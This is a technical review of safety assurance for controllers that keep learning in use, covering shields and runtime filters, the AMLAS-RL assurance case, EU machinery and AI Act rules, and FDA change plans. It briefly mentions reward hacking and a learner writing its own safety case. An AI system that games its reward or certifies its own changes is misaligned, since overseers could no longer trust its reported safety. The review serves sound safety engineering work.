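*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) recommends runtime monitors for trained networks, but warns that an agent training online would do its trial and error on the aircraft itself and could endanger the people on board. A filter could block the dangerous trials if its model were correct.

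*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a laboratory test in which quadrotor drones imitated the way spacecraft move, flying with both a learned controller and a runtime assurance filter. The researchers trained a neural network in simulation to inspect a spacecraft, then used it on the drones without further training, so the controller was frozen. The test is evidence that such a filter can work with a neural network and real measurements, but not that it can handle a learner that changes during the flight. The engine controller in Aachen did learn in use, but under a monitor without a proof.

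### Shields for learners

Computer scientists developed a similar idea for systems with discrete states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the filter a shield. The developer writes the safety requirement in a formal language, for example that a water tank must never hold less than 1 litre, and adds a simplified model of the environment. A program then computes which actions are safe in each state by treating the problem as a game against the environment.

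Suppose people draw up to 2 litres a minute from the tank, and an order to open the inlet valve takes effect one minute later. If the shield waits when the level is 4 litres, after one minute the tank could be down to 2 litres, and it could be empty by the time an order given then took effect. The shield therefore has to order the valve open whenever the level is below 5 litres.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. In both cases the guarantee applies during and after learning. It hardly depends on the learning algorithm, but it requires a model that includes everything the real environment might do. If somebody draws 4 litres in a minute, the shield may fail, just as the vehicle's filter did on the slippery road.

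### Shields that learn about the brakes

A cautious model costs performance, so the developer might let the shield measure the real conditions. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this for a train that has to stop before a certain point. The shield does not know exactly how the train responds to a command, only that

actual acceleration = θ × commanded acceleration + φ

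where θ and φ are unknown constants. It keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and uses them to calculate the braking it can count on. With the figures from the vehicle example, a lower bound of 0.6 on θ and φ = 0 guarantee 5 × 0.6 = 3 m/s², so the shield has to brake at 6 metres. If measurements raise the bound to 0.9, it can count on 4.5 m/s² and wait until 4 metres.

The developer proves in advance that the shield is safe for all values of the bounds, provided the bounds are correct. Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield adds up these probabilities and stops updating the bounds when the total reaches a fixed limit. It also prevents the learner from selecting favourable measurements. The probability of an unsafe state then cannot exceed the limit, as long as the real train behaves as the equations assume.

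In simulations with irregular tracks, learners without a shield crashed about 103 times on average during training and reached a final score of 10.0. A shield that kept its initial bounds prevented all crashes, but its learners scored only 5.8. The adaptive shield also prevented all crashes, and its learners scored 9.1.

The budget in this experiment was 10⁻⁷ per run. If a run represented a half-hour journey, that would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band even before counting hardware failures. A developer who wanted SIL 3 would need a smaller budget, and the shield would have to learn more slowly or from better measurements.

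### A safety buffer that shrinks with the error

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, build the protection into an adaptive controller. As in classical adaptive control, the equipment follows a reference model. The model has to stay inside the edge of the safe set by a buffer whose size depends on how far the equipment deviates from the model. The buffer shrinks as the equipment follows the model more closely, even if the controller never finds the true parameter values.

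In a simulation, a mass on a spring and damper of unknown strength had to avoid a pillar in its commanded path. The new controllers avoided the pillar while staying closer to it than two earlier methods did. A second version, for an unknown mass, produced rapidly changing commands when it ran at 100 updates a second. Fisher and colleagues suppressed these rapid changes by also narrowing the ranges of the unknown values during the run.

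The proof requires known ranges for the unknown values and accurate measurements of the whole state. It does not yet include limits on the available force, which is a serious gap for functional safety. A vehicle with unlimited braking force could stop within any distance, so the 3.6 metres calculation is needed only because braking force is limited.

| Method | What changes in use | What the developer must know | Guarantee under these assumptions |
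|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Only the learner | A model that covers all possible behaviour of the environment | No violations |
| Feng and colleagues | The learner and the shield's bounds | The form of the equations and the sensor noise | Violations no more likely than the safety budget allows |
| Fisher and colleagues | The controller's parameters and the buffer | The form of the equations and ranges for the unknown values | No violations if the available force is unlimited |

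### Learning returns to the safety function

With a fixed filter, the learning controller stays outside the safety function. If the filter learns its own model, however, data from operation determine when the safety function acts. Such a filter belongs to usage level A1, where ISO/IEC TR 5469 also rules out online learning.

The train shield shows how this can do harm. Suppose it learns on dry rails that the brakes provide at least 4.5 m/s², and then rain reduces the braking to 3 m/s². The shield updates a bound only when the new value is tighter, so it keeps using 4.5 and starts braking 4 metres before the stopping point. The train passes that point at about 3.5 m/s. The original, more cautious shield would have stopped it in time. The accident does not contradict the proof, which assumes that θ and φ are constant, because rain mid-journey breaks that assumption.

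The shield has only a few bounds, which, like the gains of an adaptive controller, are much easier to assess than the weights of a neural network. An engineer can also reset them before each journey. Miller and colleagues avoid learning during operation altogether. They use reinforcement learning to design the switching rule beforehand, so engineers can check the finished rule before release.

Feng and colleagues also describe a shield for tracks whose slope changes along the route. It relaxes its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement point, at a rate based on the steepest change the developer considers possible. A developer could treat friction the same way and let the estimate return to the cautious value over time. But this works only if friction has a known maximum rate of change, and a patch of oil can reduce friction within a metre.

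## An assurance case for the learner itself: the AMLAS-RL method

Even with a safety filter, a developer needs evidence about how the learner behaves. The developer can organise this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In July 2025, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS-RL, a method for building such a case for a reinforcement learning controller.

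### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance cases, also called safety cases, began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). The modern notations date from the 1990s. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) traces them to a series of major accidents, including the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. Britain now requires assurance cases for defence technology, and the standard EN 50126 requires them for railway signalling.

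Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small case for the learning water-tank controller might look like this:

- Claim: the water boils less than once in 1,000 years.
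  - Argument: the water boils only if the learner overheats it and a separate thermostat fails to cut the power. If these failures are independent, their rates multiply.
    - Claim: the learner overheats the water less than once a year. Evidence: temperature records from installed tanks.
    - Claim: the thermostat fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Evidence: 3,000 tests without a failure.
    - Claim: nothing makes both fail together. Evidence: an inspection showing separate sensors and wiring.

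Laying out the argument like this makes it easier to challenge. For example, a reviewer might point out that limescale could cover both sensors. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and the developer has to answer it with more evidence or a design change. The tree also shows which claims online learning can make false. An update might invalidate the claim about overheating, for instance, without affecting the rest of the case.

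AMLAS-RL builds on AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), mainly for offline supervised learning. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the assurance argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence in the full process. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which has a right answer for every image, a reinforcement learner has no such answers, so Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues had to change several stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

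### Requirements for a delivery vehicle

The example used for AMLAS-RL is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and should spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its load. All positions are random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

In Stage 1, the developer works out which hazards the learner could contribute to. A hazard study of the vehicle found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones put the goods at substantial risk. A collision endangers the people who have to recover the damaged vehicle. This gave three requirements:

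- The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

These limits are very loose. If a mission lasted an hour and every collision counted as a dangerous failure, the permitted rate would be 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The example can show how the method works, but not whether it could support a demanding safety claim.

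In Stage 2, the developer translates the requirements into terms the learning engineers can use. For a pedestrian detector, this might mean limiting how far the box drawn around a person may exceed the person's outline. The vehicle's learner, however, controls all of the vehicle's movements, so the requirements carry over unchanged. They apply to whole missions because nobody can judge whether a single turn of the wheels is safe without knowing what follows. Imrie and colleagues also use this stage to warn the engineers that avoiding unsafe zones and collisions may conflict with reaching the goal.

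### Justifying the simulator, the reward and the training

Stage 3 of AMLAS assesses whether the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In AMLAS-RL, these criteria apply to whatever generates the learner's experience, usually a simulator. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the conditions of use, and its sensors have to match the real ones. The training also has to expose the learner to enough different situations.

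Imrie and colleagues assume that an existing simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, perfectly captures the vehicle and its surroundings. Their case therefore doesn't have to show that the simulator is accurate, which would be one of the hardest claims to support. They leave a trial with a physical robot to future work.

Stage 3 produces three plans in place of fixed datasets. The training plan for the vehicle specifies 500 episodes with randomly placed objects, and the internal test plan specifies 1,000 trials. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see while they build the controller. This makes it harder for them to tune the controller to the final tests.

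In Stage 4, the developers design the reward, train the policy and log their choices. For the vehicle, they used the same learning algorithm as the engine researchers in Aachen. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. The total reward does not count as evidence of safety, because of the risk of reward hacking. If no candidate policy passes the internal tests, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

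### What the verification team found

In Stage 5, the verification team ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used data from 5,000 trials to build a Markov model, which reduces the vehicle's state to a few variables and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of each outcome.

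| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | Ordinary trials | Markov model | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 17.52 | 23.48 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets all three requirements in general, but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. The targeted trials revealed these failures, which had not been apparent in the ordinary trials. They recommend going back to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans.

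The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker than it looks. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% in reaching the goal would score 60.2% or better in 1,000 trials about 23% of the time. The average time in unsafe zones is also a poor guide to individual missions. If four missions in five spent 4 timesteps there and the fifth spent 64, the average would be 16, even though one mission in five far exceeded the limit.

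The figures also show a problem that none of the three requirements addresses directly. In the developers' tests, about 32% of missions ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Since successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units on average, the vehicle probably gets stuck or drives in circles when it runs out. An engineer would want to know where this happens before people have to retrieve a stranded vehicle.

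In Stage 6, engineers test the installed system in realistic scenarios, predict the mistakes the policy might make, and show that the system can detect and tolerate them. For a reinforcement learner, the log of mistakes has to record sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. The vehicle never reached this stage. If it had failed there, the developers might have added a safety filter and used the filter's proof as further evidence.

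### Which claims an update can break

AMLAS-RL covers a policy trained before release. Its Stage 3 allows further training on the physical machine after training in simulation, but the verification team tests one final policy. The method has no stage for a policy that changes after that. Under the original AMLAS guidance, developers must repeat the deployment stage for every update, which suits yearly releases but not a controller that changes many times a second.

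To extend the case to a vehicle that learns in use, the developer would have to keep at least these claims true at each update:

- The requirements still cover the hazards in the vehicle's surroundings.
- The simulator still behaves like the real vehicle.
- The experience behind the update includes enough dangerous situations.
- The new policy meets all three requirements, including near the obstacle.
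- The system can still detect and tolerate the mistakes that the new policy makes.

Suppose the vehicle, which is claimed to collide on at most 10% of missions, collects data by day and proposes a new policy every night. A computer runs the new policy through 500 simulated missions and accepts it if there are no more than 38 collisions. A policy that collides on 10% of missions has about a 4% chance of passing. The policy in the paper collided 27 times in 500 ordinary trials, so it would pass easily. Near the obstacle it collided 19 times in 250 trials, and a vehicle at the 10% limit would do that well about 12% of the time. Even the original policy would therefore need more trials near the obstacle to support the claim there.

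Repeating the test every night weakens it. If the learner produced a policy at the limit every night for a month, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. The developer would need a stricter test for each update or a cap on the number of attempts.

A more serious problem is that the same change that makes learning useful can make the simulator out of date. Suppose a new floor coating makes the wheels slip, and the vehicle learns to turn earlier. The simulator still models the old floor, so it may reject the better policy or approve one that now crashes. Somebody has to measure the new floor and correct the simulator before its results can be trusted.

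Another approach is to restrict the updates. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes how to compute a region of parameter values in which a model provably meets a specification. If an update would leave the region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside. The developer would then not have to test every new policy. However, the specifications the paper mentions concern performance on earlier tasks and the stability of predictions. A collision results from a long sequence of actions and the vehicle's response to them, so the developer would first have to prove which parameter values keep the collision rate below 10%.

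### What "acceptably safe" means for a learner

Seven years before AMLAS-RL, Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, had proposed an argument that includes learning in use. They start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide it into four:

- The current configuration is safe.
- The system can reconfigure itself safely as it learns, without introducing new hazardous behaviour.
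- If it cannot, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

AMLAS-RL is a method for gathering evidence for the claim about the current configuration. The claim about reconfiguration is the one an online learner needs, but Bragg and Habli's paper does not cover the evidence for it. Stopping might serve as the delivery vehicle's fail-safe state, unless it stops in an unsafe zone.

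They also ask who decides what is acceptable. Users and other affected people may disagree about how much risk a benefit justifies, and a learner might have to trade values such as safety and privacy against each other. Bragg and Habli warn that very tight constraints could stop a system from learning the safest behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for training in a simulator, as they suggest, but a weak reason to let a machine learn from collisions near people.

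Part of their reasoning rests on Safety-II, the idea that safety comes from a system's ability to adapt and succeed in varying conditions. Its proponents contrast it with Safety-I, their name for a traditional approach that focuses on preventing failures. Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that their account of the traditional approach bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. This objection does not undermine the four claims, because they still require a safe state and evidence for every change.

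Bragg and Habli end by asking how far a learner should be allowed to update its own safety case. If it wrote both the policy and the argument for it, an error in its model of the world could make both wrong. The November trials on the Citation illustrate this danger. A controller that had learned the elevator's effect with the wrong sign would also have calculated, from the same model, that its commands were correct.

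### Assurance cases updated in operation

Software that adapts in simpler ways can already complete part of its own assurance case. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) uses the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that selects a new configuration when conditions change. Engineers prepare most of the argument beforehand. The software then verifies that the new configuration meets three requirements and adds the result to the argument. This is feasible because four numbers describe a configuration. A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, and checking a new policy takes hundreds of trials.

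Most later methods use operating data to detect when a case is no longer valid. In *ACCESS* (2024), a program re-evaluates selected parts of the case while the system runs and reports the result without taking control. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. When an automated vehicle breaks a limit, its developers have to consider revising the argument. The paper requires that the argument never be invalid after release, so the limits have to give warning before that happens.

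The delivery vehicle shows how hard that is. Suppose an update doubles its collision rate from the permitted 10% to 20%, and an alarm sounds at ten collisions in 50 missions. The alarm would sound about 2% of the time at the permitted rate and only 56% of the time at the doubled rate, and then only after ten collisions. Bragg and Habli therefore want leading indicators, which show that a system is becoming more dangerous before an accident happens. The vehicle's closest distance to the obstacle on each mission could be one.

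Some researchers also calculate how much confidence a case still deserves. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) does this for machine learning, using a logic that represents uncertainty separately from belief. Diemert's method, Certus, lets engineers express belief in words such as "very high" and make it depend on indicators. But such results need to be treated with caution. Diemert, Shortt and Weber report that Graydon and Holloway had earlier tried to reproduce the worked examples of several numerical methods, but had little success or found the results implausible.

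None of this yet allows a changed policy to be approved automatically. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) notes that online learning can invalidate an assurance case that an authority has already accepted, and it leaves updating the case with its measurements to future work. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) still finds little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems that plan with a learned model of the world. It recommends first running a new version alongside the old one, without full control, and keeping a way to go back.

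### Arguing from goals instead of a list

With an assurance case, a developer can justify using a technique that no standard lists. NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* explains that guidelines essentially specify which evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case also has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. This lets the developer fit the evidence to the system and adopt new methods sooner. For example, the value of the Markov model of the delivery vehicle depends on whether it represents the vehicle well, and the developer can argue directly that it does. A case could also justify the additional requirements that ISO/IEC TR 5469 leaves open for technology class II, although that document would still be limited to offline learning.

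This freedom makes the reviewer's job harder. The FAA's Overarching Properties, a similar alternative to the usual aircraft software standard, require that the intended behaviour is correctly defined, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found these properties harder to enforce because they lack a clear checklist, and saw no sign of wide adoption.

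A reviewer may also accept a persuasive argument based on weak evidence. The people who write a case want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Diemert writes that this confirmation bias probably contributed to the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent external reviewers a good defence, but notes that they usually join late. Reviewers may also have to find the argument in a mass of documents, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that this can lead them to check the presentation and neglect the content.

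The AMLAS-RL paper shows how easily errors can go unnoticed. Its printed reward formula subtracts the penalty for a collision, but gives that penalty as −10, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points. Its formulas for the Markov model swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so as written they require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the programs used the correct versions, but an assessor working from the documents would have to find both mistakes.

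### How well reviewers find the gaps

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested this on three real safety cases, two for European air traffic and one for a Swiss radioactive waste store. Two reviewers read each case separately and marked faulty reasoning.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
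| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management for all European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, the reviewers had only four of the 29 fallacies in common. This was partly because reviewer A stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. But they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous, and the reviewer with more training in logic found a greater variety of problems. The most common fault in that case was evidence that did not bear on the claim it was meant to support. For example, the evidence given that a training programme for pilots had a valid design was that various parts of the programme had been specified.

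The study had only two reviewers, both air traffic cases were preliminary, and nobody checked whether the systems were unsafe. It still gives good reason not to rely on a single reviewer, especially if an online learner needs a new review after every update.

Deliberately looking for defeaters seems to help. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All used review, but only five described checking each step of the reasoning. Twelve had used defeaters. One said their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product, and found about 25 new problems the first time it argued against its own claims. About 12 of these were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks. Interviewees also reported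 that nobody knows when to stop looking for doubts.

Published assurance cases offer little help with this. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that a search of two decades of research often found partial cases with no defeaters.

It is also unknown whether assurance cases make systems safer than other methods do. Habli and colleagues, who include two of the developers of AMLAS, call the empirical evidence for the value of assurance cases weak. They point out that a company could spend the money for a case on other safety work, and that some critics prefer strict standards for each industry. They propose comparing the approaches in real projects, and expect a detailed argument to help more with a new kind of autonomous system than with a conventional aircraft brake.

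## What the law asks: self-evolving safety components and changes approved in advance

Even with an assurance case that convinces an assessor, a manufacturer has to meet the law before selling a machine. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act regulate systems that keep learning but don't ban them outright. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance, and a learning controller might need a similar arrangement.

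### The EU category for self-evolving components

The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) covers machines such as warehouse trucks and factory robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Cars and aircraft mostly have their own rules. Machines built for temporary research use in a laboratory are exempt, an exemption that may cover the engine in Aachen.

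For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need a third-party assessment. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers machines with such systems built in. The legislators included these categories partly because the systems are opaque and depend on data, which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe.

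The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- The body examines the design as a type, and the manufacturer ensures that every copy matches it.
- The body assesses the manufacturer's quality system.
- The body examines each machine individually.

The first procedure suits an online learner poorly because 500 trucks that learn separately soon stop matching the approved type. Examining each truck would show only how it behaved that day. Under the second procedure, the body could at least examine how the manufacturer controls the learning, though it would not see the resulting policies.

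### What the manufacturer has to foresee

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour may cause later in its life, if those hazards are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. Late braking is an obvious example for a truck that learns to brake. But the manufacturer cannot foresee everything that a truck in an open environment may learn from.

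For control systems, the manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

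The regulation therefore allows a safety function to learn in use if the learning cannot create a hazard, whereas the table in ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows only offline learning. A manufacturer could meet the regulation's condition with a stability proof for a simple adaptive controller, but a large neural network would need a fixed mechanism, such as a safety filter, that makes every possible change harmless.

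If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. This exception is little help to the manufacturer of an online learner if a frozen controller could do the same job and meet the requirement.

Detailed standards are still in development. The draft of a new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, addresses unintended self-developing behaviour of AI, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Manufacturers do not have to follow such standards, but those that don't must justify their own solution in the technical file.

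### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The regulation defines 36 terms, but not "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers most components based on machine learning, even if they stopped learning before release, because their behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, which would mean more assessments. But the legislators' reasons do support it, since a frozen network can be just as opaque and dependent on data as one that keeps learning.

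The law's introduction supports the opposite reading. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network fits the first half of this description because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second half less well because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual way. The rule on risk assessment also concerns evolution during the machine's life, which a frozen network does not undergo.

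The narrower reading, which excludes frozen networks, fits the word "self-evolving" better, but the text does not settle the question. The 2026 amendments did not settle it either, because they changed only three articles of the Machinery Regulation and added no definition.

For some products, the answer makes little practical difference. Logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are on a second list. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. As long as no such standard covers neural networks, products on this list that use them need a notified body anyway.

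The answer matters more for a frozen network built into a machine on neither list, such as an ordinary warehouse truck. On the narrower reading, the truck's manufacturer could assess the network without any outside check, even if the network performs an emergency stop.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment. The Act's high-risk rules originally applied directly to machinery, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, ended that direct application. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

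The European Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation itself. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a late amendment that remained disputed for a long time. The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for other systems.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components | 20 January 2027 |
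| AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise the two-year wait. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, with no record to explain why. The wait is no longer than for other products, and the Machinery Regulation's own rules apply much sooner. But the regulation requires records of safety-related decisions only for self-evolving systems, and only to show national authorities that the machine complies. If the forklift's network is frozen and the narrower reading is correct, the manufacturer would not have to keep such a record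 until the new requirements apply.

The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that serves only to optimise performance no longer counts, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A learning controller that brakes late and relies on the emergency stop could fall outside the definition, because it is not malfunctioning.

### Learning after release under the AI Act

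Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a truck wrongly learns that one aisle is slippery and starts avoiding it. It then collects no more data there, so it never corrects the mistake.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

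Much depends on how specific this description has to be. A statement that the weights will change to improve braking describes almost nothing. The rule mentions performance as well as the system, so the provider should arguably also state how well the system will perform after learning.

An outside body does not always check the description. For a high-risk controller in a heating or gas network, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so "approved in advance" can mean that it approved its own plan.

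Article 43 no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation, although the section containing the rule on feedback loops is. The Machinery Regulation has its own narrow definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs certain new protective measures.

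This definition suits a mechanic fitting a stronger motor better than a controller that keeps learning. The manufacturer planned for the controller to learn, but not for the particular behaviour it learned. Whoever modifies the machine must have it reassessed, and with online learning there may be no such person. A dangerous learned change would break the rule against hazardous changes to settings, but might not trigger a new assessment. The first assessment therefore has to cover the behaviour the controller could later learn as well as its behaviour when sold.

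### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a medical device, describing the modifications it intends to make later. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

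Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan. The first describes the planned modifications. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, including what data it will use, how it will retrain the model and which tests the new version must pass. The third assesses the modifications' impact, individually and together.

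Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to state whether changes happen automatically or through human action, and whether all devices receive the same change or each adapts to its own hospital or patient. A plan can therefore include an automatic change on a single device, but permission to learn whatever raises the reward would not be enough, because the manufacturer must specify the change closely enough to validate it.

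In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a change control plan. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It is a much easier case than a braking controller because it advises a trained person, who can ignore a bad suggestion, while a truck acts on its controller's command within a fraction of a second.

### A change plan for a warehouse truck

A manufacturer could write a similar plan for a warehouse truck with a top speed of 2 m/s. The truck makes an emergency stop when its scanner detects a person within a set distance. With new brakes it can slow down at 4 m/s², so it needs

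2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres

to stop, plus 0.2 metres for a delay of a tenth of a second. The manufacturer sets the distance at 1 metre, which leaves a margin of 0.3 metres. If wear reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the truck needs 1.2 metres, and the original setting is no longer safe.

The plan therefore lets the truck adjust this distance. At the start of each shift, it makes a test stop at full force in an empty area, measures how far it travelled and adds the margin. A separate neural network with 100,000 weights controls everyday braking and learns from each week's journeys.

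| | Emergency stopping distance | Everyday braking network |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | One number | 100,000 weights |
| Bounds | 1.0 to 1.6 metres | A separate program limits speed to 2 m/s and everyday braking to 2 m/s² |
| Automatic changes | Increases only | One new version a week, if it passes the test |
| Test before a change | None beyond the measurement for an increase; 300 staged stops without a failure for a decrease | 3,000 simulated journeys, with results no worse than those of the original release |
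| Response to trouble | The truck goes out of service if it needs more than 1.6 metres | The truck returns to the previous version after six emergency stops in a week |

The 300 stops would show, at 95% confidence, that the emergency stop fails less than once in 100 demands, which is the upper limit for SIL 2. A technician would run this test after fitting new brakes, before shortening the distance again.

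The plan responds to problems differently in the two columns. If a new braking network performs badly, it is sensible to go back to an older version. But when the brakes are worn, the older value for the stopping distance is more dangerous than the newer one, so the truck has to stop operating instead.

### What a reviewer can check before release

A notified body could review the whole range of the emergency stopping distance. In steps of 10 centimetres, the range has seven settings. Five loads and four floor types bring this to 140 combinations, so testing each one ten times would take 1,400 stops.

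For the values in between, the reviewer can also argue that a longer distance makes the truck start braking earlier than the version that has already passed. If the measurement misses some wear, the truck keeps its current distance, which is never shorter than the original, so it is no worse off than a truck with a frozen setting. The train shield in the earlier example could cause an accident because it learned to brake later, which this truck cannot do on its own. The reviewer would still have to check that earlier stops do not cause other accidents, such as by making loads fall or surprising a driver behind.

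This component would keep learning inside a safety function. The manufacturer would have a good case under the Machinery Regulation, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 would still rule the component out at level A1.

The everyday braking network is much harder to review. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of combinations would have about 30,000 digits. Before release, the reviewer can examine the limits on speed and braking, the training data, the simulator, the test and the conditions for going back, but not the policies the network will learn later. The reviewer has to rely on the test to reject the dangerous ones.

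Some weaknesses in such a test are easy to find in advance. If the plan compared each version only with the one before and accepted stopping distances up to 1% longer, the distance could grow by 68% in a year of weekly updates. The plan therefore compares every version with the original release.

The condition for going back to the original network can be met by chance, and it can be slow to catch a bad version. Suppose the original network causes two emergency stops a week on average. Six or more then occur by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, so a fleet of 500 trucks would produce about eight false alarms a week. If a new version triples the average to six, a truck has only a 55% chance of reaching the threshold of six stops in the first week. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but also cause more false alarms. Whatever the threshold, the truck goes back to the original network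 only after people have already been in front of it.

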